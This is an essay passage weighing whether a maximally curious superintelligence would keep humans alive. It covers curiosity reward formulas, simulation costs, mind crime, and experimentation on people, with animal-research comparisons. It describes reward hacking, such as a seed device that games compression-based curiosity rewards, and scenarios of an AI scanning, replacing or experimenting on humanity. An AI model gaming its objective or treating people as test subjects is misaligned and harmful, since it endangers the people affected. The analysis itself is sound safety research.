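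But Schmidhuber's agent looks for ways of "finding or creating" patterns, so it can make its own. He once illustrated the reward with a world of red and blue boxes, in which every red box holds a new pattern that is easy to learn and every blue box holds noise. The agent only has to learn to open the next red box. An agent that could make red boxes would do better still, and it would not need anyone else to supply them.

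Yudkowsky made this objection in the question session after the talk. The AI could build a device that works as follows:

1. The device picks a secret number at random, called a seed. Let it be 128 bits long.
2. A pseudo-random generator, which is a short program, stretches the seed into a million bits that look like noise.
3. The AI records the million bits and cannot shorten them.
4. The device reveals the seed. The AI can now replace the million bits with the 128-bit seed, because it already has the generator.

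The AI has saved 999,872 bits. In the earlier example with invented numbers, a theory of one person saved at most 1,800 bits over 1,000 observations, so one run of the device saves more than 550 times as many. The next run needs only a new seed. In *Unforeseen maximum*'s version, the device encrypts a regular stream of ones and zeros and then reveals the key, which has the same effect. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that this seems hollow to a human, but an AI that wants only simple explanations of its observations has no reason to care about that.

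The device does not defeat every definition of curiosity. Much depends on what exactly the AI is rewarded for.

| Reward | What one run of the device yields | Does the trick work? |
|---|---|---|
| Surprise | 1,000,000 bits, before the seed comes out | Yes, though plain static does as well |
| Bits saved in storing the AI's history | 999,872 bits | Yes |
| Improvement in the AI's compression program | Nothing, if the program could already use a seed | Only if each device follows a new rule |
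| Information gain about anything at all | 128 bits | Yes, by repetition |
| Information gain about the laws of nature | Nothing | No |

The third row is the closest to Schmidhuber's formula, which compares how well an old and a new program compress the same history. If the old program could already use a seed, it would shrink the history as soon as the seed appeared, and the AI would have learned nothing about compression. So, strictly, the simplest form of Yudkowsky's device would give the AI no reward under this formula. It would give a reward if each device followed a different rule for the AI to discover, as with the red boxes.

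An older Schmidhuber design, from 1997, does better. Two halves of the agent bet against each other on the outcome of experiments, and the half that is wrong gives reward to the half that is right. Neither half can predict the device's output before the seed comes out, and both can predict it perfectly afterwards, so neither gains anything by betting on it. If one half learned the seed in advance, the other would presumably learn to refuse the bet. But such an agent still doesn't particularly need humans, because it can use any source of patterns that one half spots before the other.

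Musk's stated goal, to understand the universe, is closest to the last row of the table. Yudkowsky's device does not defeat that goal, because a random seed reveals nothing about the universe, but it does defeat several of the formulas a developer might use to approximate it. A developer who noticed the problem could forbid seeds, but *Unforeseen maximum* warns that an AI denied one strange option will often choose a similar one next. The developer might also miss the problem during testing, while the AI's options are still limited.

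Looks (2010), in *Compression Progress, Pseudorandomness, & Hyperbolic Discounting*, credits Steve Rayhawk with a related point, that some things that are interesting by Schmidhuber's definition do not interest people. Looks adds that humans are irrationally impatient, so they like rewards in a form that keeps them from having too much too soon, and that this preference often outweighs their interest in compression progress. If Looks is right, people enjoy art partly because of a weakness that a pure compression seeker would not share, and such an AI would have less use for human artists than Schmidhuber's theory suggests.

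### Humans as a source of truths

In *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, Yudkowsky and Soares make a more general argument that does not depend on any formula. They argue that even a superintelligence that cared about truth above all else would be deadly, because keeping people happy, healthy and free is an inefficient way to produce truths.

This is hard to dispute as a claim about humans as researchers. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, but civilisation uses roughly 20 trillion watts, or 2,500 for each person. Less than one percent of that energy goes into thinking, and very little of the thinking is research. The rest of the energy heats homes, grows food and moves people, which makes them healthy and free. An AI that wanted only discoveries would not use energy this way.

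The claim that other arrangements of matter would be more efficient sources of discoveries is weaker when the discoveries are about humans. No other arrangement is a more efficient source of facts about how human history will turn out, because no other has a human history. Whether keeping humans is efficient then depends on how much the AI wants those facts compared with others. An AI that counts all truths equally can fill its memory with facts about prime numbers, but if it wants to understand everything in the universe, including people, it needs some humans, not necessarily happy ones, or a good record of them.

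In *Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?*, Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that an AI with a drive for interesting things might build minds to study or talk to, and that for almost any set of values, the most fascinating minds would not be human. Anna Salamon, then a researcher at the Singularity Institute, similarly argued at the 2009 Summit that even an AI that wanted trading partners could probably design better ones than people, according to attendees' notes in *Singularity Summit* (Jata, 2009).

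There are so many possible minds that a curious AI is unlikely to find the human kind most interesting. This argument would be decisive if the AI's tastes were unrelated to humanity. But they may be related, since today's language models learn from human writing and are often surprised by the same findings as people. Even an AI that loved human-like minds could prefer an altered version to the originals. Yudkowsky and Soares think the result would probably be horrible if an AI did find something like humans the most fascinating thing possible. Zvi likewise doubts that people would enjoy being part of a humanity that an AI had optimised to be interesting to it.

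They support their general warning with an experiment on beetles. Early twentieth-century biologists had wondered why foxes did not evolve to eat fewer rabbits, since overhunting leads to famine. The reason is that natural selection mostly acts on individuals, and a fox that holds back leaves fewer cubs. In the late 1970s Michael Wade and his colleagues bred beetles under conditions that did favour groups with restrained growth. Some beetles laid fewer eggs or took longer to mature, and some became cannibals that ate larvae, but none learned to leave food for others. This is only an analogy for AI, because evolution has no understanding and a superintelligence would have a great deal. It does illustrate how easy it is, with Musk's argument, to make the mistake of thinking of a pleasant way to reach a goal and assuming that an optimiser will choose it.

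### Measures of complexity and where humans rank

An AI could judge how interesting something is by its complexity, but where humans rank would depend on how it measured complexity. Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest program that produces an object. By this measure, random static scores highest for its size, well above humans, because no program that produces it is much shorter than the static itself.

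The physicist Charles Bennett's concept of logical depth gives a more appealing answer. Logical depth is roughly the time a computer needs to produce an object from its shortest description. Static is shallow because its shortest description is a copy of it, which a computer can print at once. A plain crystal is also shallow, because a short program can quickly repeat its pattern. A living thing is deep because evolution needed a very long sequence of steps to get from simple chemistry to a brain. In *Universal ethics*, Delahaye and Vidal use logical depth to measure what they call organised complexity, and propose three duties: to preserve it, increase it and recursively promote it.

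Humans do well on this measure but do not come first, because every species alive today has a lineage as old as theirs, and a rainforest contains many species. A computer can also make deep objects by working on hard puzzles for a long time and storing the answers. Depth is measured in computing steps rather than years, so a fast enough machine could overtake evolution. An AI that wanted as much depth as possible might therefore replace people with puzzle solvers. Delahaye and Vidal's moral duty to preserve would count against replacing people, but a maximally curious AI has no moral duties.

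Could a developer put humans first by definition? A proposal debated in *Depth based supercontroller objectives take 2*, on the discussion site LessWrong, was to measure depth relative to human history. Let D(u) be the depth of a possible future and D(u given h) its depth for a computer that already has a record h of human history. One version would have the AI maximise

D(u) − D(u given h)

which is the part of the future's depth that comes from humanity. A puzzle solver that owes nothing to people scores about zero, as intended. But the score cannot go much above the depth of human history itself, and a perfect copy of the record already reaches that. The AI could store the copy and stop. A commenter on the proposal had a different worry, which is that human brains compute inefficiently, so the shortest computational route to almost any result would bypass them.

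### Irreversible loss and the value of waiting

The best defence of Musk's premise is that humanity is irreplaceable, whether or not it is the most interesting thing in the universe. Humanity is the product of about four billion years of evolution, with accidents at every stage, and an AI that destroyed it could not run the same history again. It is also the only case within reach of a species that evolved from simple chemistry and went on to build thinking machines, which is a stronger reason to preserve it than uniqueness alone, since every pebble is unique. An AI that wants to understand the universe may one day have questions about humanity that it cannot yet foresee.

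In 1974, the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and independently Claude Henry, studied irreversible decisions, such as whether to flood a valley for a dam. They showed that a decision-maker who expects to learn more later should give extra weight to the reversible option, because it keeps the choice open. Arrow and Fisher called this extra weight quasi-option value.

Suppose humans teach the AI 4 units of knowledge a century, and a replacement made from the same resources would teach it 6. Suppose also that there is a 10 percent chance the AI will discover, by the end of the first century, a question that only living humans can answer, and that this would make them worth 30 units in the second century.

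| Plan | First century | Second century, on average | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace humans now | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| Commit to keeping them throughout | 4 | 0.1 × 30 + 0.9 × 4 = 6.6 | 10.6 |
| Keep them, then decide | 4 | 0.1 × 30 + 0.9 × 6 = 8.4 | 12.4 |

An AI that considered only two options, replacing humans or keeping them throughout, would replace them, because replacing them is worth 12 units and keeping them is worth 10.6. If it takes into account that it can decide later, it waits, because waiting is worth 12.4. The quasi-option value is the difference between 12.4 and 10.6, or 1.8 units. An AI can therefore have a reason to spare humans even when it has found something more interesting, which Musk's remarks about rocks or robots don't show.

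With these numbers, the AI waits to replace humanity only if the chance of an important question is above one in twelve, and it would not wait at all if it could learn 8 units a century from the replacement. Even if it waits, in nine cases out of ten the question never comes up and the AI replaces humanity a century later. People would be safe for longer only if new questions kept seeming likely, and a superintelligence that had studied humans for centuries might expect few. It could also keep only a small population in case a question came up.

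The argument also assumes that the loss cannot be undone or made up for. Nineteenth-century collectors who stuffed birds for museums did not know that later biologists would read DNA from the skins. This is a good reason to keep things whose future use nobody can foresee, but not necessarily to keep them alive, since the biologists needed only the skins of dead birds.

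## Would it need living humans once it had studied them?

A biologist can read a bird's DNA from a stuffed skin, but needs a living bird or a good recording to study its song. Humans may likewise be worth keeping alive for what they will do next. That protects them only while the AI cares about their future behavior and can't simulate it accurately.

### Interest that fades

In Scientific American's *Falling Walls* (2017), an essay he wrote ahead of a conference talk in Berlin, Schmidhuber predicts that life will continue to interest a minority of AIs, with the brief qualification "at least as long as they don't fully understand it". The qualification follows from his theory, in which the reward for learning progress stops when there is nothing left to learn, so an AI able to finish studying life would eventually lose interest in it.

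Something like this has happened to rats. Alexander points out on Astral Codex Ten that scientists have occasionally built colonies of extremely happy, well-adjusted rats to see what would happen. Once they had found out, they stopped maintaining the colonies and went back to experiments such as timing how long rats struggle before they drown.

Musk has described an observer that behaves in much the same way. In the Dwarkesh Podcast interview, he said that if humanity lives in a simulation, the most interesting outcome is the most likely one, because whoever runs the simulations will switch off the dull ones ("We terminate the boring simulation"). On this view, humanity survives as long as it is interesting enough for somebody to keep paying for the computing. However seriously he means this, he is imagining an observer that cares only about interest, much like a maximally curious AI, and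 that destroys worlds it finds boring.

Musk's defenders can reply that people are not rats. A rat colony today does much the same things as one a century ago, while in that century humans have invented computers, new religions and hundreds of kinds of music. Suppose that humanity starts out with 1,000 units of material that the AI doesn't know but could learn. The AI learns a tenth of what is left each year, and people then add 5 new units. In year t it learns

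5 + 95 × 0.9^(t − 1)

units, which comes to 100 in the first year, about 38 in the eleventh and 5.5 in the fifty-first. The AI's interest in people never falls to zero, but it settles at the 5 units a year that they add. By then the richness of past human history no longer matters. What counts is how fast people produce things that the AI could not have worked out for itself, and whether it could learn more than 5 units a year from something else.

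That rate may be low, because a superintelligence would reach most scientific and mathematical results before people did. It is more likely to learn something from new slang, jokes and cults, since nobody can derive these from the laws of physics. But a new joke may only rearrange things the AI already understands.

### Whether interesting things run out

In *Deep Utopia*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2024) considers how long novelty can last, though he is concerned with people's boredom rather than an AI's. He imagines a "solved world" in which machines do all the necessary work, and asks whether very long lives and enormous populations would use up the opportunities to be interesting. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, he allows that a reader might exhaust the interest of Shakespeare after a few decades of study, and that the supply of profound truths within human reach may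 be limited. But a cup of tea on someone's 200th birthday may be as good as one they drank a century earlier. People can enjoy things they have stopped learning from, whereas a maximally curious AI would get nothing from them.

Bostrom also compares a life that has stopped developing to a living kaleidoscope, which keeps making new patterns under a fixed set of rules. He finds sameness at one level and endless novelty at another. The sameness is a problem for an AI that wants to understand things, because once it had worked out the rules, each new pattern would be just another example of them.

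His remedy for people who run out of art is to adjust their standards of interest so that they notice finer differences. People might do that to keep enjoying art. The AI has no similar reason to adjust its standards for the sake of humans, since it could leave its standards as they are and study something else. Bayesian Investor's *Book review* (2024) describes coming away from these chapters confused about what kind of interestingness to value. The developer of a curious AI would have to settle that question, at least roughly, before switching it on.

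Alexander's review of the book gives a sports example that also applies to the AI. If science fully understood genes and training, a computer could tell every weightlifter exactly how much they would lift next year, and the sport would lose its suspense. Baseball would stay suspenseful longer, because no model can predict every gust of air, so the best forecast might give one team a 78.6 percent chance of winning. An AI that had finished studying humans might see all of human life this way, understanding the people completely but unable to predict every chance event that affects them. It would then need living humans only if it wanted to know what actually happened to them, as well as how they work.

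### Replacing people with simulations

Even an AI that wanted to keep watching humans might prefer to watch simulated copies. Alexander doubts that leaving society intact is an efficient way to study it. He suggests that an AI might dissect a few thousand people to learn the basic principles, then simulate humans in whatever situations it liked. Most of these simulations could be crude, like the citizens of the city-building game *SimCity*, who have little more than preferences about traffic. He predicts that a maximally curious superintelligence would scan everyone, vaporise the originals because they were inconvenient, and run many simple simulations and perhaps a few detailed ones. He expects it would then lose interest and take the Earth apart to build a very large particle accelerator.

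Yudkowsky and Soares expect little better from an AI that valued humans as historical relics. In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they suggest it might keep brains "in amber", or a digital file of how people's atoms were arranged, and perhaps occasionally run a copy of somebody. In the most plausible story they know in which humans go on living, the AI sells its record of Earth to distant aliens, who run the digitised humans for their own purposes.

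Would simulating humanity be affordable? Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, consulted more than 30 experts and judged it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ operations a second are enough to perform tasks as well as a brain does. There are about 3.15 × 10⁷ seconds in a year, so a year of thought by eight billion people takes

8 × 10⁹ × 3.15 × 10⁷ × 10¹⁵ ≈ 2.5 × 10³² operations

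Bostrom (2003), in *Are you living in a computer simulation?*, cites a rough estimate of 10⁴² operations a second for a computer with the mass of a large planet, built to designs that engineers can already describe. Such a machine could do a year of human thought in

2.5 × 10³² ÷ 10⁴² = 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ seconds

or a quarter of a billionth of a second. The estimate for a single brain could be wrong by a factor of a million without changing the picture much. Carlsmith finds anything from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ plausible and gives less than a 10 percent chance that the true requirement is above 10²¹. Schmidhuber puts the ceiling for ten billion brains together at about 10³⁰, or 10²⁰ each.

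| Operations a second per brain | Where the figure comes from | Operations for a year of humanity | Billionths of a second on the planet-sized computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | Low end of Carlsmith's range | 2.5 × 10³⁰ | 0.0025 |
| 10¹⁵ | Carlsmith's main estimate | 2.5 × 10³² | 0.25 |
| 10¹⁷ | High end of Carlsmith's range | 2.5 × 10³⁴ | 25 |
| 10²⁰ | Schmidhuber's ceiling | 2.5 × 10³⁷ | 25,000 |
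| 10²¹ | Carlsmith thinks a higher figure unlikely | 2.5 × 10³⁸ | 250,000 |

Even the last row comes to only a quarter of a thousandth of a second. Bostrom makes a similar calculation for the mental history of humankind. He assumes 100 billion people who live 50 years each and gets 10³³ to 10³⁶ operations. His factors multiply to about 1.5 × 10³⁴ to 1.5 × 10³⁷, but the computer would still need no more than 15 millionths of a second.

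An AI could do this without turning a planet into a computer. Bostrom also cites a design by the engineer Eric Drexler for a machine the size of a sugar cube, not counting its cooling and power supply, that would carry out 10²¹ instructions a second. If one instruction is roughly equivalent to one of Carlsmith's operations, each cube could run a million brains in real time. Eight thousand cubes, roughly a bucketful, could run as many brains as there are people alive. Simulation takes away one reason to keep living humans, but any reason to kill them would have to come from something else the AI wanted to do with the Earth.

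### What the estimate leaves out

A quarter of a billionth of a second is a measure of how much work the computer has to do. The AI would have to wait longer than that for the results. Light travels only about 7.5 centimetres in that time and needs some 40 thousandths of a second to cross a planet the size of Earth, so simulated people at opposite ends of the machine could not exchange a word that quickly. The delay gives the AI little reason to keep living humans, because a computer that took a minute to simulate each year would still run about half a million times faster than history.

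Carlsmith's figure is also for a computer that performs tasks as well as a human brain, given the right software. Such a computer might write a novel as good as a certain author's without writing the one that author would have written. Copying a particular person may take more computing power and certainly takes more data. Memory can be a tighter limit than speed. Carlsmith notes that the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich could not store the strengths of all the connections in his brain simulation, which would have taken 10,000 terabytes, so his program had to rebuild the brain's anatomy at every time step.

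The AI would also have to get the data out of people's heads. By Schmidhuber's figures, the human cortex has more than 15 billion neurons with about 10,000 connections each, or at least 150 trillion connections per person. Researchers who map brains at this level of detail today cut dead tissue into very thin slices. A superintelligence could probably invent a gentler method, but curiosity alone would give it no reason to use one unless it expected to learn more from the person afterwards.

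Bostrom thinks simulating people's surroundings would add little to the computing power needed, because the simulation only has to look right to its inhabitants. It could leave out the microscopic structure of the Earth's interior, store distant stars in compressed form, and fill in microscopic detail only when somebody looks through a microscope. If anyone noticed a mistake, the simulator could edit that person's brain or rerun the simulation from a few seconds earlier.

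These shortcuts would help a simulator fool people, but they would ruin an AI's attempt to predict them. A virus that mutates unobserved can start a pandemic, and a person with an edited memory no longer acts as the original would have. For accurate forecasts, the AI would have to simulate much more of the physical world, though nobody knows how much more. Even if the surroundings took a million times as much computing power as the brains, the planet-sized computer could simulate a year of humanity in about 0.25 milliseconds. But Bostrom considers it infeasible to simulate the whole universe down to the quantum level without radically new physics, so the AI would have to leave something out, and its copy would not be exact.

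### Processes without a shortcut

The physicist Stephen Wolfram has a theory that seems at first to give living humans better protection. He found in the 1980s that tiny programs with very simple rules can produce behaviour so complex that nobody can find a formula for it. Wolfram (2023), in *Will AIs Take All Our Jobs and End Human History—or Not?*, calls such a process computationally irreducible, meaning that the only way to find out what it will do is to go through the same computation. He argues in *Can AI Solve Science?* that no AI can expect to systematically "jump ahead" of such a system, because the AI's computations are at most equally sophisticated.

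If human history is irreducible, a superintelligence cannot use an equation to jump ahead to the next century. Something has to go through every step, but it doesn't have to be living humans. Wolfram derives irreducibility from the idea that all systems whose behaviour isn't obviously simple can do equivalent computations, whether they are made of brain tissue, electronics or something else in nature. If he is right, a computer can go through the same steps as a brain. It can also go through them faster, because irreducibility only rules out skipping steps.

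Individual people may not be computationally irreducible. Wolfram thinks brains specialise in "fundamentally shallow" computations, roughly those that pass information through without repeatedly feeding it back, and he says a shallow enough computation can't be irreducible. Much of what a person does in the next minute might therefore be predictable. A society over decades is more likely to be irreducible, because people keep reacting to what others have done.

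Wolfram argues that there will always be discoveries to make, because every irreducible process contains infinitely many "pockets of computational reducibility", which are features that someone can predict without running the whole process. But he finds irreducible processes almost everywhere, including in programs a few lines long, so an AI could have an endless supply of discoveries without keeping anyone alive. He accepts that nothing about humans is special at the level of computation. He does consider their particular history special, and that gives Musk's argument more support.

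### Curiosity about what humanity will actually do

A simulation of humanity will not stay faithful to the original, because small errors grow. Weather forecasters face the same problem. Two runs of a weather model that start from almost identical conditions drift apart within weeks, until they agree on the climate but not on which days it rains. Suppose that an AI's copy of the world is wrong by one part in a trillion at the start, and that the error doubles every week:

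error after t weeks = starting error × 2^t

If an AI's scan of humanity were accurate to one part in a trillion and its forecasting error doubled every week, then after 40 weeks the error would be as large as whatever the AI was trying to predict, since 2⁴⁰ is about a trillion. A scan a thousand times more accurate would add only ten weeks. To forecast a century, or 5,200 weeks, the AI would have to begin with an error of about one part in 10¹⁵⁶⁵. The starting error and doubling time are invented, but slower growth would only postpone the problem, and chance events such as radioactive decay would keep adding errors that no scan could remove.

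Tiny errors in a simulation of human affairs would soon have large effects. A child's genes depend on which of many millions of sperm reaches the egg, so a few seconds' delay can give the same parents a different child. Within a few years, most babies in the simulation would be different people from those in the real world. After a century and a half, the two worlds would have no living person in common.

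The simulation would then show what a humanity like ours might do, but the AI would need to observe living people to learn what they actually do. It could use these observations to correct its simulation, as forecasters do when they feed new measurements into their models. This need for observation is the best reason a curious AI could have for keeping humans alive after it had scanned them, and it would remain however much computing power the AI had.

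How much real human history is worth to the AI depends on what the AI is curious about. If it wants to know how civilisations rise and fall, it will learn more from a million simulated histories than from the real one, which runs only once. The real history differs from the simulated ones largely through accumulated accidents, like the gusts of air in Alexander's baseball game, and an AI rewarded for learning progress would get no reward for studying accidents that carry no pattern. To want the real history anyway, it would need something like the attitude of a fan who insists on seeing the match itself and not a reconstruction with the right statistics. Many people feel this way about history, but it is an additional preference, and a mind could understand the universe very well without it.

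Musk assumes that a curious AI would have this taste. He told Patel that one thing it would try to understand is "where will humanity go?" Zvi replies that this question is easiest to answer if humanity goes nowhere. As with the emptied solar system, an AI that only wanted to know the answer could make it certain by killing everyone. Zvi adds that Musk's goal of understanding the universe could mean that humans should understand it, which requires humans, or that some mind should. Musk himself says the AI would be more intelligent than humans, so it could meet the second goal without them.

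A defender could say that Zvi is being too literal, because someone who wants to know who will win a football match would not stop the match to settle the question. But football fans also want the match to take place, which is different from wanting to know the result. An AI that similarly wanted human history to unfold, and not only to know how it turns out, would have a lasting reason to let it continue.

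An AI that wanted to keep watching humanity might still change how many people there are. The future of ten thousand people in one valley would also show where humanity goes. Musk's argument works only if the AI wants to see what billions of people do when it mostly leaves them alone, and Zvi doubts that leaving them alone would make the universe as interesting as possible to an AI.

### Mind crime

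If the AI does simulate people, they might be able to suffer. Bostrom coined the term "mind crime" in his book *Superintelligence* for harm that an AI does within its own computations. One example on LessWrong is an AI that wants to predict human behaviour and creates simulations detailed enough to be conscious. The simulated people suffer through whatever scenarios the AI tests, and then it discards them. An AI curious about how people behave in a famine could cause this kind of suffering by simulating one, without touching anyone outside the computer.

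Whether a simulated person can feel anything is disputed. In his 2003 paper, Bostrom assumes that a computer would have conscious experiences if it reproduced the workings of a brain in fine enough detail, for instance down to individual synapses. He calls this assumption quite widely accepted, though not uncontroversial. If it is false, the simulated people would feel nothing, and an AI that replaced humanity with them would end human experience. If it is true, the planet-sized computer could simulate about four billion years of conscious life for eight billion people in one second, using Carlsmith's estimate of the computing power each brain needs. That is more than six million times as much human life as there has ever been.

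The AI could do all of this without intending to. The entry on mindcrime on the Alignment Forum, a site for research on AI alignment, describes how an AI trying to predict people well could end up running computations that are people. An efficient AI might track the probabilities of many possible thoughts and feelings at once instead of simulating any exact person, but such a model could still do enough of what a brain does to be conscious. The number of models also isn't limited by the number of living people, because an AI could consider many possible versions of each person.

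Irreducibility makes this problem worse. If shortcuts could predict people, the AI could use crude models like the citizens of *SimCity*, which presumably feel nothing. The harder people are to predict, the more closely a useful model has to follow what happens in a real brain, and the more likely the model is to be conscious. Keeping the living population would not prevent the AI from creating conscious models, because an AI that watched people would probably also try to predict them.

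Bostrom considered whether advanced civilisations might all give up simulating their ancestors because of the suffering involved. He was not convinced, since people tend to regard the existence of the human race as good, and a civilisation would also have to enforce the ban. A maximally curious AI would have no moral objection to such simulations, so its developers would have to build one in.

One proposal is to give the AI a test, called a nonperson predicate, that sorts programs into "definitely not a person" and "don't know", and to let the AI run only programs in the first group. A test that always returned "don't know" would be safe, but it would stop the AI from modelling anyone. A useful test has to clear some programs complex enough to predict human behaviour, which requires knowing a good deal about what makes something a person. Developers could not safely ask the AI to work that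 out by predicting what humans would conclude after a thousand years of thought, because it might do so by simulating people thinking for a thousand years.

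## Would it experiment on people?

Once an AI had learned everything it could by watching people, it could learn more by changing something in their lives and recording what followed. It could try many of these changes on simulated people first, but it would need living people to check that the simulation was right. Musk expects an AI that finds humanity interesting to let it "grow and prosper", but that interest could also lead the AI to experiment on people, as interest leads scientists to experiment.

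### Watching and intervening

Suppose the AI studies thousands of villages. In half of them people sing together every week and trust their neighbours, and in the other half they do neither. The AI has never seen one trait without the other. It considers two explanations equally likely: singing together creates trust, or trust makes people want to sing.

Both explanations predict exactly this pattern, so looking at another village leaves each of them with a probability of 1/2:

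information gain = ½ × log₂(½ ÷ ½) + ½ × log₂(½ ÷ ½) = 0 bits

A million more villages would also yield 0 bits. Now suppose the AI stops the singing in one village. If singing creates trust, the trust will disappear. If trust leads to singing, it will remain. Either result makes one explanation certain and rules out the other:

information gain = 1 × log₂(1 ÷ ½) = 1 bit

The AI learns more about the cause by disturbing one village than from all the villages it only watches. The computer scientist Judea Pearl built a mathematical theory of causation around this difference between seeing and doing.

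Results from real villages would be less clear-cut. Suppose that after the singing stops, trust disappears in nine villages out of ten if singing creates it, and in one out of ten, for unrelated reasons, if it doesn't. Silencing one village would then give the AI about 0.53 bits of information on average. To reach odds of 729 to 1, the AI would have to silence three villages and get the same result in each.

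A maximally curious AI has no reason to wait for what economists call a natural experiment when it could run the experiment itself. If a flood destroyed the singing hall in some villages and not in others, the AI could get its answer without interfering with anyone, and with cameras everywhere and enough patience it would observe a great many such events. But it could get the answer sooner by closing some of the halls itself.

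Closing a hall does little harm, but the bit would count the same in the formula if the harm were great. A careful experimenter would not stop the village's singing by killing its choirmaster, because grief might also affect how much people trust each other and spoil the result. A purely curious AI would have no other objection, and it would not have even that one if it wanted to study the effects of the harm itself, such as how long neighbours keep sharing food in a famine.

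### Control groups and captivity

On Astral Codex Ten, Alexander suggests that an AI might find human suffering more interesting than human flourishing. It might also find both interesting and let half the world flourish while the other half suffers as a control group. Or it might prefer to keep people in tanks and poke them to see what happens. He adds that he strongly wants to avoid vivisection (being cut open alive for study).

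The fears that a superintelligence would use people as a control group, keep them captive or vivisect them all exaggerate things that experimenters do. A control group shows what would have happened without the treatment, captivity keeps other influences constant, and vivisection exposes the parts of a body while they are working. A superintelligence could probably see inside a working brain without cutting it open, so vivisection may be the least likely of the three.

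Using half the world as a control group would be poor design. If 10,000 people flourish and 10,000 suffer, the AI can estimate the difference between the groups' answers to a yes-or-no question with a standard error (roughly, the typical error due to chance) of about 0.7 percentage points. Four billion people in each group would reduce that to about 0.001 points, which is more precision than almost any question requires. An AI that wanted to learn as much as possible would do better to divide eight billion people into 400,000 experiments of 20,000 people each. Many of the experiments might be harmless or even pleasant, but the AI would interfere in everyone's life.

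Doctors also withhold treatments from control groups, but they ask patients to consent first, and an independent committee can stop a trial early if the treatment is clearly working. A curious AI would stop a trial only when it could learn nothing more from it.

### Fruit flies and laboratory mice

Alexander argues, in short, that fruit flies fascinate many researchers but seldom benefit from it. That is true of individual flies, but the species has benefited. Stock centres keep tens of thousands of laboratory strains alive because geneticists want them. For most of the past century, nobody had a practical way to freeze the strains and revive them later, so staff had to keep moving living flies to fresh food. Curiosity has preserved these flies reliably, but in bottles, and partly because there was no frozen archive to replace them.

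A defender of Musk could say that flies are too simple to tell us much about how a curious mind would treat people. Mammals are a better test, and scientists experiment on enormous numbers of them.

| Where and when | Count | Share for basic research |
|---|---|---|
| World, 2015 (estimate) | 192.1 million animals | Unknown |
| United States, 2017–18 (estimate) | 111.5 million rats and mice a year | Unknown |
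| EU and Norway, 2023 | 7.97 million animals used for the first time | 34.4 percent of procedures |
| Great Britain, 2025 | 2.54 million procedures | 54 percent of the 1.32 million experimental procedures |

Katy Taylor and Laura Rego Alvarez made the world estimate, which includes animals that laboratories killed for their tissues or bred and never used. Carbone (2021), in *Estimating mouse and rat use in American laboratories*, scaled up the American figure from 16 large institutions. The two estimates are hard to reconcile, since the United States alone would account for more than half of the world total, so both are uncertain. *An Insufferable Business* reports that 79 percent of countries publish no statistics, which explains part of the difficulty. The European total comes from the European Commission's *Summary report on statistical information on the use of animals* (2026), by way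 of EARA, the European Animal Research Association, and the European share comes from Science|Business' *Animal use has decreased in all regulatory testing areas*. The British numbers come from the Home Office's *Annual Statistics of Scientific Procedures on Living Animals, Great Britain 2025* (2026).

Basic research is the category closest to curiosity, because it aims to expand knowledge of living things. It accounts for about 700,000 procedures on animals a year in Great Britain alone, a little over a quarter of a total that includes the breeding of genetically altered animals. Most of the rest serves medicine, safety testing or breeding, so curiosity is not to blame for the whole total.

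The rules that restrict animal research do not depend on how interesting the animals are. British law covers vertebrates and cephalopods such as octopuses, and gives extra protection to cats, dogs, horses and primates. A researcher who wants to use one of these must show that no other species would do. They have this protection because people are fond of cats, dogs and horses and because primates are like us, not because scientists can learn more from them than from pigs or rats. The Home Office counted 91 experimental procedures on cats in 2025, while mice accounted for 56 percent of all experimental procedures, or roughly 740,000. In the United States, the Animal Welfare Act excludes laboratory rats and mice, which make up about 99.3 percent of the mammals at the institutions Carbone surveyed. Laboratories use more mice because they are cheap, breed quickly and have proved very useful to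 biologists.

### Chimpanzees in the wild

Musk and his critics both compare humans with chimpanzees. When Patel pointed out on the Dwarkesh Podcast that people trying to understand the universe do not expand the chimpanzees' territory, Musk replied that they have made "protected zones for chimpanzees". Patel asked whether that was the best humans could hope for. Musk said that Grok would care about expanding human civilisation, but humans' treatment of chimpanzees gives no reason to expect this. In 2018 he had drawn the opposite lesson. He told Axios that *Homo sapiens* became much smarter than other primates and pushed them into very small habitats, and he warned that AI could do the same to people.

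The population figures fit the warning better. *Concerted conservation actions to support chimpanzee cultures* (Wessling, Whiten and colleagues, 2025) reports that Africa once had one to two million chimpanzees and now has fewer than 460,000. *Human-Borne Pathogens* gives a lower estimate of 172,000 to 300,000. National protected areas cover only 17 percent of the range of the western chimpanzee, one of four subspecies. *Illegal Hunting and Chimpanzee Distribution in the Seringbara Region* reports that western chimpanzees declined by 80 percent between 1990 and 2014, mainly because of farming, poaching and mining.

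Scientific interest did not prevent the decline of chimpanzees. Wessling and colleagues note that the western subspecies is among the best studied and the closest to extinction. The Citizen's *Tanapa steps up conservation efforts for Gombe chimpanzees* reports that the population at Gombe in Tanzania, where Jane Goodall began her research in 1960, fell from about 150 to about 77 by 2024. The Taipei Times (2019) quoted forty chimpanzee researchers who had all watched their study groups become isolated in "forest ghettos".

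But farmers and miners cleared the forests, not the people studying the chimpanzees. A curious AI would have both a scientist's interest and the power to decide what happens to the land, so the fairest test is what happens where researchers are present. In the Taï forest of Côte d'Ivoire, Sophie Köndgen and colleagues (2008) found that respiratory viruses caught from people had killed chimpanzees under study, but also that the researchers' presence protected chimpanzees there by keeping poachers away.

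Mountain gorillas have done better still, and Senckenberg, a German natural history institution, credits long-term, intensive conservation for their growth. Martha Robbins and colleagues (2011) found that in the Virunga mountains, the population of gorillas that were used to people grew by about 4 percent a year, while the population of those that were not shrank slightly. Rangers followed and guarded the first group every day, and vets freed them from snares and treated their illnesses. Tourists pay well to see gorillas, so curiosity helped to fund this work. But the work went far beyond observation, and an AI that only wanted to watch would have no reason to do most of it.

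### Chimpanzees in American laboratories

American laboratories were interested in chimpanzees because the animals resemble humans. The US Air Force acquired young chimpanzees from Africa in the 1950s and sent one, named Ham, on a short space flight in 1961. In 1986 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's medical research agency, began breeding chimpanzees for AIDS research. Chimpanzees infected with HIV rarely became ill, which made them a poor model of the disease. The NIH stopped breeding them in 1995, when it had a surplus that was expensive to feed and house.

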